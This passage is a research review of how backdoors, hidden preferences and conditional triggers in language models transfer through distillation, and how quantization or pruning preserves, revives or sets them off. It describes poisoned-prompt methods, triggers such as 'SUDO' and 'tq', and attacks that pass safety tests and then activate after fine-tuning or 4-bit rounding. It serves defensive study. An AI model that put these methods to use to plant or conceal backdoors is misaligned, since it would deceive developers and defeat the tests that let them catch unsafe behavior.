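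*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes one explanation of how number lists can carry a preference in language models. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a few "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. For example, an owl-loving model might write 7 where a cat-loving one would write 3. When the student's training skipped these tokens, most of the effect disappeared.

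Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they don't explain why training on a number such as 7 would make a model favor owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a model's internal signals to change its behavior. On their account, the vector makes the model favor cats and also has accidental effects on the numbers it writes. A student built from the same model can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar vector, which makes it favor cats too. A student built from a different model doesn't learn the right vector from the numbers, because the same concept has different accidental effects in that model.

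Several tests support this. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even though the instruction stayed in place. Undoing the student's change along its own learned vector removed more than half of its preference. Across 16 animals, how well a vector worked when Blank and colleagues added it directly correlated at 0.75 with how well the preference for that animal transferred. Students learned even random vectors from their teachers, but these had no meaning, so they produced no visible trait.

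*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer, which is further evidence that the links are accidental.

A single steering vector probably can't explain everything a student learns from its teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which no model could have encountered before. They removed digits and related words from the teacher's text and trained a student on the remaining token probabilities. The student explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The best steering vector they could find matched the student on whole-number inputs like those in the training data. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector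 fell to 11% and the student to 29%. These results are for the most successful of three random networks. The students for the other two did slightly worse than a simple linear formula.

The effect also depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that preferences transferred best at an intermediate LoRA size and not at all when they trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full training. The exam results of Mansurov and colleagues are therefore puzzling, because their students were trained on all weights and the one that gained most on ARC was smaller than its teacher. A different mechanism may explain those results.

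### Why conditional behavior transfers less easily

A model with a preference for owls has that preference, in some sense, on every prompt, including a request for numbers, whereas a backdoored model should behave like a clean one until the trigger appears. Mansurov and colleagues give this difference as the reason their backdoors did not pass through text, and it fits both the divergence-token and the steering-vector explanations.

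But a model also doesn't use exam knowledge while writing number lists. Nor does it use the ability to count letters, which transferred easily in *Beyond Owls*. A student trained only on the text of 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on counting questions. The important difference may be how the teacher was trained. Training a model to count letters does nothing to keep its other answers from changing. Backdoor training normally includes clean examples that keep other answers the same, which would suppress the differences a student could learn from. T-MTB weakens that protection by deleting the trigger words from the clean examples.

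Dubiński and colleagues also ran the best test of a conditional trait. They trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and students with the same starting weights learned to match its probabilities on about 90,000 of these lists. The lists contained no names or French.

| Prompt | French answers, teacher | French answers, student |
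|---|---|---|
| Woman's name from the teacher's training | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Woman's name not in that training | 95.1% | 20.2% |
| Man's name, or no name | 0% | 0% |

The students learned both the behavior and its condition without seeing an example of either. For names from the teacher's training, the three students' rates were 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%.

The setup favored transfer in two ways. Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the backdoored teacher, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do. They also applied LoRA only to the attention layers. When they applied LoRA of the same size to all layers, French answers never exceeded 1%.

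The backdoor also passed through text, but it took far more data. One student trained on 4.5 million lists and first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. The need for more data is consistent with the calculation about noise, although the experiment used a different teacher and different LoRA settings, so the amounts of data aren't directly comparable. The result also suggests that the 3,000 lists Mansurov and colleagues used were too few to show that text blocks backdoors in general.

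In the text experiment, Dubiński and colleagues gave the teacher its backdoor by adding one fixed vector to its internal signals at the end of every prompt, instead of fine-tuning it. The vector was there whether the prompt contained a woman's name, a man's name or a list of numbers, but the backdoor behavior appeared only with the trigger. This kind of backdoor can therefore affect the numbers the teacher writes even when the trigger is absent. So the third premise of the compression argument, that ordinary data don't exercise the hidden behavior even in part, is false here. A backdoor that is inactive until the trigger appears would be much harder to pass on this way.

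Using a student from another model family prevents most subliminal learning, but an attacker who chooses a dataset's examples may get around this. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores existing pairs of better and worse answers by how much an instruction such as "You love owls" would increase a model's preference for the better answer. It keeps the highest-scoring pairs, and training on them also passes the trait to different models. The method has spread general traits, and a trait that appears only under certain conditions would be a harder test.

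Distillation can turn a general trait into a conditional one. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and every training example included an instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. When asked for its favorite animal, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that instruction and 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. The teacher had no backdoor, but the student acquired a hidden behavior triggered by the ChatGPT instruction. A developer who tested the student only under the usual instruction would have missed it.

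## What a student learns from a few triggered prompts

Developers often take distillation prompts from public datasets. An attacker who publishes a backdoored teacher may also slip prompts containing the trigger into one of those datasets. The attacker doesn't have to write answers for these prompts, because the teacher supplies the answers or the probabilities.

### Rare words in on-policy distillation

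Fu and colleagues tested this with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes each response and the teacher supplies only token probabilities. Their triggers are uncommon words that fit naturally into a prompt. For example, one request for help with shoplifting opens by mentioning an atlas beside some planning notes, and the clean version replaces "atlas" with "map". The teachers showed the planted behavior at least 85% of the time with the trigger and at most 10% of the time without it.

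The students started as clean models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and were trained once on about 10,000 prompts. When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the students' attack success rate on harmful requests ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%, depending on the pair of models. At 2%, the highest rate was 89.2%. Also at 2%, a trigger that makes the model label positive film reviews as negative worked more than 90% of the time in every pair, and one that makes it write like a pirate worked 69% to 77% of the time.

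Fu and colleagues compared four methods at 2% exposure, using a Llama 3.2 teacher and student with 3 billion parameters each.

| Method | Who writes the text | Attack success | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Student | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Sequence distillation | Teacher | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Logit distillation | Teacher | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Logit distillation with the on-policy loss | Teacher | 53.3% | 16.7% |

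The last method uses the same loss as on-policy distillation, so the difference between their results suggests that training on the student's own text helps the backdoor spread. The gap is smaller after subtracting false triggers, with on-policy distillation at 73 percentage points and ordinary logit distillation at 53. Sequence distillation also passed on the backdoor here, although it failed to do so with Mansurov and colleagues' backdoors. Their students' training data contained no triggered prompts, whereas these students trained on the teacher's harmful answers to about 190 of them.

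### Locating the signal

A student might occasionally write a harmful answer by chance, and a backdoored teacher would then reinforce it whenever the trigger was present. To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues deleted all of the student's harmful responses and trained on the rest. Attack success still rose with exposure in much the same way.

Harmless responses can still train the student toward the hidden behavior. If the student starts a refusal with "I" but the teacher, with the trigger in its prompt, gives "You" a probability of 0.9 at that point, the loss includes that 0.9 even though the student never writes "You".

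Fu and colleagues then altered the teacher's probabilities directly. For prompts that differ only in the trigger word, let ℓ_C be the log-probability of a token without the trigger and ℓ_T its log-probability with it. They split these into

M = (ℓ_C + ℓ_T)/2 and Δ = (ℓ_C − ℓ_T)/2,

where M is what the two predictions share and Δ is the effect of the trigger. In the condition they call "Removed", the student learns from M alone on both prompts, after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the teacher complies with probability 0.01 without the trigger and 0.9 with it, and refusing is the only alternative, the student's target becomes 0.23 in both cases. In "Misdirected", half of the pairs keep the teacher's original predictions and the other half swap them, so the differences are as large as before but no longer go with the trigger.

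Under "Removed", the difference between the student's behavior with and without the trigger fell to nearly zero. Under "Misdirected", it shrank and in some settings reversed. The first result is almost guaranteed, since a student with the same target for both prompts isn't trained to treat them differently. The second is more informative because it shows that large differences in the teacher's probabilities don't create a backdoor unless they consistently follow the trigger.

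### Why a backdoor can appear suddenly

On-policy distillation usually minimizes a reversed version of the earlier loss,

loss = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/q(a)),

where π is the student's probability and q the teacher's. Its gradient with respect to the student's logit for token a is

∂loss/∂z(a) = π(a) [log(π(a)/q(a)) − loss].

The factor π(a) makes the gradient tiny for a token the student almost never generates. Suppose the triggered teacher complies with probability 0.95 and refuses with probability 0.05.

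| Student's probability of complying | Gradient in ordinary logit distillation | Gradient in on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.95 | −0.001 |
| 0.01 | −0.94 | −0.07 |
| 0.1 | −0.85 | −0.46 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.74 |

An on-policy student therefore learns an unfamiliar behavior very slowly at first. As the behavior becomes more likely, the gradient grows, and learning speeds up.

Image-captioning models show this pattern. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a faint texture blended into the image as the trigger and refusal as the hidden behavior. A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA student with a 13-billion-parameter teacher never refused when 10% of its training images carried the trigger, but refused 99.4% of the time when 12.5% did. For a Qwen student and teacher at 7.5%, the refusal rate averaged 66.5% over three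 runs with a standard deviation of 57.6 percentage points, which fits two runs near 100% and one at zero.

These thresholds are far above the 0.5% that was enough in the text experiments. One possible reason is that a clean model almost never refuses to describe an ordinary photograph, so the student starts near the top of the table. The image students also trained only a small LoRA add-on, which may have slowed their learning.

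Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, found a similar delay in text. They considered a developer who trains a student to refuse harmful requests more often, using a teacher that refuses them unless the prompt contains "SUDO". The students trained on 1,000 clean prompts plus 10 to 100 triggered ones.

Before distillation, a Qwen2.5 student with 3 billion parameters answered about 33% of harmful requests, with or without the trigger. After eight passes through data that included 30 triggered prompts, it answered 66.1% with the trigger and 3.5% without it, so a safety test without the trigger would show a large improvement.

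With 10 triggered prompts, the student answered 2.4% of triggered requests after eight passes, 44.7% after twelve and 67% after sixteen. The backdoor was already forming during the first eight passes. Luo and colleagues found that the student's most likely token on triggered prompts gradually came to match the teacher's more often before the attack success rate rose. A low attack success rate early in training is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor won't transfer.

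The speed also depends on which tokens the loss covers. Computing the loss over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so developers often use only the student's most likely tokens, or only the one token that the student wrote. In the experiment with 10 triggered prompts, the 16 most likely tokens gave the 44.7% after twelve passes, while one token gave 1.9%. A token outside the chosen set gets no direct feedback from the teacher, and its probability changes only a little to keep the total at 1. In the image study, Fu and colleagues found that students picked up the backdoor with less exposure when the loss used the teacher's most likely tokens instead, but these students often refused even without the trigger.

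### Two proposed defenses

Fu and colleagues propose a defense, Difference Gated Distillation, that tries to detect the trigger's effect on the teacher. It looks for uncommon words in each prompt and replaces them with synonyms, using a language model to check that the meaning stays the same. The student responds to the original prompt, and the teacher computes its probabilities for both versions of the prompt. Wherever the teacher's two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from the prediction for the rewritten prompt.

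In the 3-billion-parameter Llama pair at 2% exposure, this reduced attack success from 89.2% to 15.0% and the false trigger rate from 15.8% to 5.0%. Fine-Pruning, the defense from 2018, left attack success at 50.8%. ONION, an older defense that deletes words that look out of place, left it at 30.8% with 21.7% false triggers. The gap between triggered and clean prompts was about 10 points under both ONION and the new method, so the new method's main advantage is that the student answers fewer harmful requests overall.

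Fu and colleagues use a very strict threshold, replacing the teacher's prediction when the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions exceeds 0.0025. If a synonym changes a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.95 and there is only one alternative, the divergence is already 0.0046, so the method also discards many harmless differences. Raising the threshold to 0.02 improved the student's instruction-following score from 71.3% to 78.1% and its MMLU score from 59.8% to 64.3%, but it also raised attack success to 40.0%.

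The search also skips common words, so it would probably miss composite triggers made of them.

Luo and colleagues suggest a simpler defense that needs no guess about the trigger. They train on only the token the student wrote and cap how strongly the teacher's feedback can change its probability. In one pair with 50 triggered prompts, attack success after sixteen passes was 20.2% with the cap and 80.4% without it. In another, the cap had almost no effect by the twelfth pass (69.5% against 70.3%). They conclude that the cap delays the backdoor but doesn't reliably prevent it.

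### The teacher's backdoor or the student's own

A student can have a high attack success rate without having inherited the teacher's backdoor. It might refuse after any odd string, or it might have learned a backdoor from the triggered examples, as it would have with any teacher. Sumit and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities.

The trigger is the string "tq", which makes the teacher refuse an ordinary request with a fixed sentence. Some teachers learned the trigger at random positions in the instruction, and others only at the end. The students were smaller models from the same families, with 0.5 billion parameters for Qwen and 1 billion for Llama and Gemma. They learned from the teacher's text and probabilities on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

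The researchers then gave each model the same 120 instructions with the trigger, with each of six control strings such as "zx", and with nothing added. Selectivity is

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆)/6,

where A is the refusal rate with the trigger and each C is the rate with one control string. Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of the time after "tq" and 51% after the control strings, so their selectivity was 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19% of the time, for a selectivity of −0.03.

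The table gives the refusal rate after the trigger, then the average rate after the control strings. The last column is for students that trained on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Student | Selectivity, teacher → student | Selectivity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
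| Qwen, random | 96%, 51% | 16%, 19% | 0.45 → −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama, random | 100%, 38% | 47%, 28% | 0.61 → 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random | 100%, 14% | 79%, 26% | 0.86 → 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, end | 100%, 99% | 95%, 44% | 0.01 → 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, end | 100%, 71% | 97%, 6% | 0.29 → 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, end | 100%, 13% | 97%, 17% | 0.87 → 0.81 | 0.77 |

Randomly placed triggers became less selective in every family, but for different reasons. The Qwen student hardly acquired the backdoor, while the Gemma student acquired it but refused more often than its teacher after the wrong strings.

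Distillation could make a trigger at the end of the instruction more selective. The Llama teachers refused after most short strings, while their students refused after "tq" and almost nothing else. A tester who tried some other string would be much less likely to find the student's backdoor than the teacher's.

The Llama students probably learned this narrow rule from the data. Students trained without a teacher learned almost the same rule from the 150 poisoned examples, and the three distilled students all had a selectivity of about 0.91, though their teachers ranged from 0.09 to 0.61. Gemma students also learned the trigger at the end nearly as well without a teacher. Replacing the teacher would therefore not have protected either family from an attacker who could write both the prompts and the answers.

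The Qwen student did need its teacher, though apparently not to learn to refuse after the trigger. Sumit and colleagues trained another set of Qwen students on the teacher's text without its probabilities. These students refused 62% of triggered prompts, compared with about 10% for students trained without a teacher. Both sets saw the same refusal on triggered prompts, so the difference must come from the answers to the clean ones. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can more easily imitate a teacher from its own model family, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. The students' average loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's text and about 2 on the human-written answers, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

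The trigger's position in the training data also determined where it worked in the student. Gemma teachers that learned the trigger at the end still refused 44%, 84% and 89% of the time when it appeared inside the instruction. Their students refused 10% to 14% of the time when it appeared there, but 85% to 88% of the time when it was at the end. Someone who tested the trigger only inside the instruction would wrongly conclude that distillation had mostly removed the backdoor.

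A backdoor triggered by ordinary words can spread to other ordinary requests. In one Qwen experiment, the trigger was a sentence asking the model to keep the current regulatory climate in mind. The teachers also refused about 83% of the time after similar sentences about meeting rooms, schedules or the weather. After requests about the answer itself, such as asking for a concise one, the teachers refused about 7% of the time and their students about 27%. Users would notice this backdoor sooner, since many ask for concise answers.

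When none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was close to zero because the students rarely gave the planted refusal after either the trigger or the control strings (at most about 3% of the time). They may have refused using different words.

### How many triggered prompts are enough

The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of exposure. Fu and colleagues found substantial transfer at 0.5% exposure, but Sumit and colleagues found that their Qwen students learned almost nothing at 2%, even with the trigger always at the end.

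The disagreement looks larger in percentages than it is because the datasets differ in size. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the data, both in training from scratch and in fine-tuning. In the table, a pass is one run through the training prompts.

| Study | Student | Triggered prompts | Passes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
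| Fu and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion parameters | about 50 | 1 | 31.7–71.7% |
| Sumit and colleagues | Qwen, 0.5 billion, trigger at end | 60 | 2 | 7% |
| Sumit and colleagues | Qwen, 0.5 billion, trigger at end | 150 | 2 | 95% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen, 3 billion, same-size teacher | 50 | 8 | 73.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen, 3 billion, larger teacher | 50 | 8 | 7.3% |

Comparing the studies by number of prompts narrows their disagreement but doesn't resolve it, since about 50 prompts were enough in one study and 60 were too few in the other. Student size probably explains some of the remaining difference. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student was the smallest in either study and the only one that couldn't learn the trigger at the end without a teacher. Fu and colleagues' use of on-policy distillation may explain more of the difference, given how it compared with the other methods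 in their tests.

Whether the student and teacher share a starting point may also matter, as it does in subliminal learning. Luo and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student picked up the backdoor easily from a teacher built from the same model, but barely at all from a 7-billion-parameter teacher with the same number of triggered prompts. The student's size can't explain this difference. None of Sumit and colleagues' students shared a starting point with their teachers. But some of Fu and colleagues' students were also much smaller than their teachers, and the backdoor still transferred at 0.5%.

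The number of times a student sees the trigger isn't decisive either. When Luo and colleagues used a same-size teacher, 10 triggered prompts over twelve passes gave 44.7%, while 30 prompts over four passes gave 2.2%, even though the student saw a triggered prompt 120 times in both cases. Souly and colleagues similarly noticed that, in ordinary poisoning, packing many poisoned examples into each training batch made them less effective, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior. A developer therefore can't apply one safe percentage to every distillation run.

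### Poisoned data with a clean teacher

The teacher doesn't have to be backdoored at all. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, start with a clean image classifier and poison only the student's data. The student's loss is

(1 − λ) × (error on the dataset's labels) + λ × (difference from the teacher's outputs).

In the usual attack, an attacker adds a small white square to pictures of deer and labels them as frogs. The attack success rate is close to 100% at λ = 0, where the student learns only from labels. It falls to nearly zero at λ = 1, where the student learns only from the teacher, because the clean teacher still classifies the pictures as deer despite the square.

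Ma and colleagues get around this by making tiny changes to each deer picture until the teacher classifies it as a frog. They then add the white square and keep the picture only if the teacher still classifies it as a frog. The label now matches the teacher's output, and the student learns to associate the square with frogs.

At test time, the researchers added the square to otherwise unaltered pictures of deer. When they had made the changes with one common method, the student labeled 99% of these pictures as frogs at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. A student distilled on clean data labeled 3% to 4% of them as frogs. The attack did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures, and it worked at least 99% of the time on students with 3.0 million to 11.2 million parameters.

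Poisoning 10% of the deer pictures gave an attack success rate of about 75%. Deer are one of ten classes, so this is about 1% of the dataset. The success rate depended heavily on the method of altering the pictures, and one well-known method gave only 6% to 13%. Ma and colleagues think students sometimes learn to recognize the alterations instead of the square, and the test pictures contain the square but not the alterations.

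These experiments used image classifiers and only a few pairs of classes, and the attacker needed to check the teacher's predictions. Still, they contradict the claim that compression adds nothing new, at least when the attacker can choose some of the data.

### Comparing a student with its teacher

Sumit and colleagues recommend testing the teacher and the student on the same instructions with the trigger added, with control strings added and with nothing added. The control strings distinguish a backdoor that failed to transfer from one that became broader. These strings should probably include near misses such as "TQ", which the study did not test. The trigger should also appear in several positions, since the Gemma students would otherwise have looked much safer than they were.

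The most demanding step is to train another student on the same prompts without the teacher. If this student also has the backdoor, the training data are enough to produce it, and the developer has to clean them. If only the distilled student has it, the developer should suspect the teacher, but the data could still be harmful. The altered pictures in the image attack work through the teacher's mistakes, and the triggered prompts in on-policy distillation come without answers, so both could look harmless without the teacher. Distilling from a trusted teacher on the same prompts would help to show whether the problem is in the original teacher or the data.

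It also helps to read the student's answers, because an inherited refusal can look like a sensible response to a strange prompt. Mansurov and colleagues asked a student for a database query with "BadMagic" inserted in the request, and it replied that "BadMagic" was not valid in the query language. About a third of that student's refusals after "BadMagic" cited the trigger as the problem. A tester could mistake such a reply for ordinary error checking unless they knew that the original model answered the same prompt.

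All of these comparisons require a suspected trigger. A developer can use them to learn where a known backdoor came from and how far it has spread, but not to find a backdoor without some idea of its trigger.

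## Behavior that ordinary quantization leaves in place or brings back

A quantized model, unlike a distilled student, keeps the backdoored weights in rounded form, so whether the backdoor survives depends on how much rounding error it can tolerate.

### Backdoored image classifiers at 8 and 4 bits

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) trained two image classifiers, one on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and one on the traffic signs of GTSRB. They added a small white square to 10% of the training images and labeled them all as one chosen class. They then ran five backdoor detectors on each classifier at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits.

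| Dataset and precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Neural Cleanse | Other four detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | Detected | Missed |
| CIFAR-10, 8 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed | Missed |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed | Missed |
| GTSRB, 32 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | Detected | Missed |
| GTSRB, 8 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed | Missed |
| GTSRB, 4 bits | 95.6% | 99.3% | Detected | Missed |

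The backdoors survived in every test, but the 8-bit result is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the network's weights may have stayed at full precision. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which by default converts only fully connected and recurrent layers. Their ResNet-18 has a single fully connected layer, at the end, and no recurrent layers.

The 4-bit test is more informative because it rounded the weights of every convolutional and fully connected layer. The traffic-sign classifier kept both its accuracy and its backdoor. The CIFAR-10 classifier lost 38 points of accuracy but only 9 points of attack success. As with the heavily pruned models, the difference between those two drops is hard to interpret without the false trigger rate, which Pandey and Ye don't report.

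Other experiments mostly had similar results. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, a control model with an ordinary backdoor kept an attack success rate above 90% at 8 bits. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) concludes that quantizing models that process both images and text either leaves the backdoor working or ruins the model's answers to clean inputs.

### Why a detector can fail while the backdoor works

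Pandey and Ye emphasize that all five detectors failed at 8 bits. But four of them had already missed both backdoors at full precision, so Neural Cleanse was the only one that quantization could make worse.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign every image to that class. A backdoor lets a small change to an image move it into the target class, so the pattern for that class should be unusually small. On CIFAR-10 at full precision, the target class's pattern had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 across classes. The typical distance from the median was 15.4, so the target class stood out.

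At 8 bits, the search gave the same size, 27.9, for every class. Pandey and Ye suggest that discrete weights create flat regions and jumps in the loss, which leave the search without useful gradients. But Neural Cleanse adjusts the pattern on the image, not the weights, and a network with rounded weights can still respond smoothly to changes in its input. The detector also worked on traffic signs at 4 bits, where the weights were much coarser.

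The software may explain the difference. For the 4-bit test, Pandey and Ye rounded the weights but did the calculations at 32 bits. PyTorch's 8-bit layers are built for running a model and normally don't pass gradients back to the input. Without those gradients, the classifier would not influence the search, which would shrink the pattern to the same size for every class. If so, a defender could convert the rounded weights back into ordinary numbers and run the search on those.

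The 4-bit failure on CIFAR-10 had a different cause. Rounding had disturbed all the classes so much that the target no longer stood out, even though the square still worked on 91% of images. The target class's pattern had a size of 222.9, but another class's was smaller, at 189.5, and the typical distance from the median had grown to 33.9.

### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

A behavior that is absent at full precision may be gone or only suppressed, and quantization can sometimes show which. The clearest evidence comes from machine unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular material, such as a copyrighted book, without retraining it from scratch.

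Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning on models fine-tuned on the Harry Potter novels or on BBC news articles. They used two basic methods, gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten, and negative preference optimization, which treats that text as an example of a bad answer. Either method alone ruins the model, so they added a second objective to preserve related knowledge, which either trains the model on text it should remember or keeps its probabilities on that text close to the original ones.

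The table gives the results for the novels. The score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage overlaps with the real one.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with matched probabilities | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference, with training on retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
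| Negative preference, with matched probabilities | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

In the control (last row), quantization did not make a model reproduce novels it had never been fine-tuned on, so the unlearned models must still have contained the text. With unlearning methods that preserve other knowledge, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted material at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave almost the same results as simple rounding.

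Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. The grid step is then 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, 4-bit rounding turns both values into 0, while 8-bit rounding keeps them distinct. When 4-bit rounding erases the change in most weights, the quantized unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized original, which retains what it learned from the novels.

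This can't be the whole explanation, because some weights lie close to a rounding boundary. If unlearning raised many weights by 0.5, and their starting values were spread evenly across the grid, only 2% of them would cross a boundary at 4 bits. But each of those would jump by 25, so the average change would still be 0.5. Rounding would make the effect noisier without erasing it.

*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) argues that the averaging fails because of how the training software stores weights. Its 16-bit format has larger gaps between large numbers than between small ones. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so a training step of 0.00001 rounds back to the starting value. Near 0.001 the gap is about 0.000008, and the same step changes the weight. This rounding freezes 83% to 95% of the weights, and the changes are concentrated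 in weights close to zero. Some 4-bit formats round a wide band around zero to exactly zero, so those weights end up the same with or without unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues' code stores weights this way, so some of the recovery they found may come from a software setting that developers could change rather than from unlearning itself.

### The same effect with pruning

A small 2026 replication used a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, and questions about invented authors, who could not have appeared in its earlier training data. The researcher compared three unlearning methods. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on retained text, SimNPO is a form of negative preference optimization, and RMU pushes the signals in one layer toward a random direction. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer to questions about the forgotten authors, including after magnitude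 pruning.

| Method | Unlearned | 8 bits | 4 bits | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

A model trained without these authors scored 0.104, and one trained on all of them scored 0.992. Pruning 30% of the weights therefore reversed nearly all of the unlearning. A developer running ordinary tests would have seen only an improvement, because GradDiff had lowered the model's general score to 0.465 and pruning 20% of the weights raised it to 0.637.

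The researcher compared the weights before and after unlearning. SimNPO's changes were about twice as large as GradDiff's and three to four times as large as RMU's, which is consistent with its better resistance to 4-bit rounding. The changes were concentrated in small weights, which magnitude pruning removes first. In one type of feed-forward matrix, 76% of the weights GradDiff changed most were among the smallest 10%. Freezing would produce this pattern, and the training framework used in the replication stores weights in the way that causes freezing by default on a single GPU.

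The concentration of changes in small weights doesn't explain all the pruning results. RMU's changes were the least concentrated, yet pruning 20% of the weights restored nearly all the knowledge it had suppressed. SimNPO's changes were more concentrated, but much less of the knowledge returned. The size of the changes seems to matter at least as much as their location. The replication doesn't include pruned or quantized versions of the model trained without data on the authors, though Zhang and colleagues' control makes it unlikely that compression alone produced the answers.

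An unlearning method that works better at full precision doesn't necessarily work better at 4 bits. *DurableUn* (2026) compared seven methods on questions of the same kind and found no recovery of the forgotten material at 8 bits. GradDiff produced the most forgetting at full precision, but its score for the forgotten material rose 18.9-fold at 4 bits.

Several methods prevent most of the recovery. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten. With gradient ascent and matched probabilities, the score for reciting the novels was 16.6 before quantization and 16.4 at 4 bits, but the score for material the model should have kept fell from 46.5 to 35.5. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by changing the model's internal representations, also found no consistent recovery at 4 bits, though quantization made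 the model somewhat less useful. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes counting how many of the changed weights still have a different value after rounding, as a direct check. Distilling an unlearned model into a new student can also make the forgetting last.

The mechanism that brought back knowledge of a novel could also affect backdoors. Rounding to 4 bits might bring back a backdoor that a developer suppressed with slight fine-tuning, or remove one that an attacker planted with equally slight fine-tuning by restoring the clean model. Pandey and Ye's classifiers learned the backdoor together with everything else they learned, so rounding had no earlier clean version to restore.

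### A behavior that waits for fine-tuning

Rounding can also bring out behavior the model has never shown before. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that behave well until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. At each training step, the attacker fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 50 steps on general instructions, measures how well the copy shows the unwanted behavior, and uses the copy's gradient to update the original. A second loss term keeps the original's outputs close to those of a clean model, and a third rewards the unwanted behavior when random noise is added to the weights.

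In one test, a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters showed the unwanted behavior, mentioning McDonald's, in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate to 11.3% with programming data, 27.5% with mathematics and 48.3% with medical questions. After fine-tuning on another set of general instructions, the rate was 0.1%, probably because those examples taught the model to answer similar questions without the advertisement.

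Gloaguen and colleagues had not designed the attack around quantization, but 4-bit quantization also set it off.

| Version of the attack | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.3% | 0.4% | 91.8% |
| Without the noise term | 0.3% | 0.3% | 55.5% |
| Without simulated fine-tuning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Four-bit rounding therefore triggered the behavior more reliably than the fine-tuning the attacker had prepared it for. Random noise also triggered the behavior. Noise of size 1 in each layer raised the rate to 11.6%, and noise of size 2 raised it to 99.1%. Even the version trained without noise reached 94.5% at size 2.

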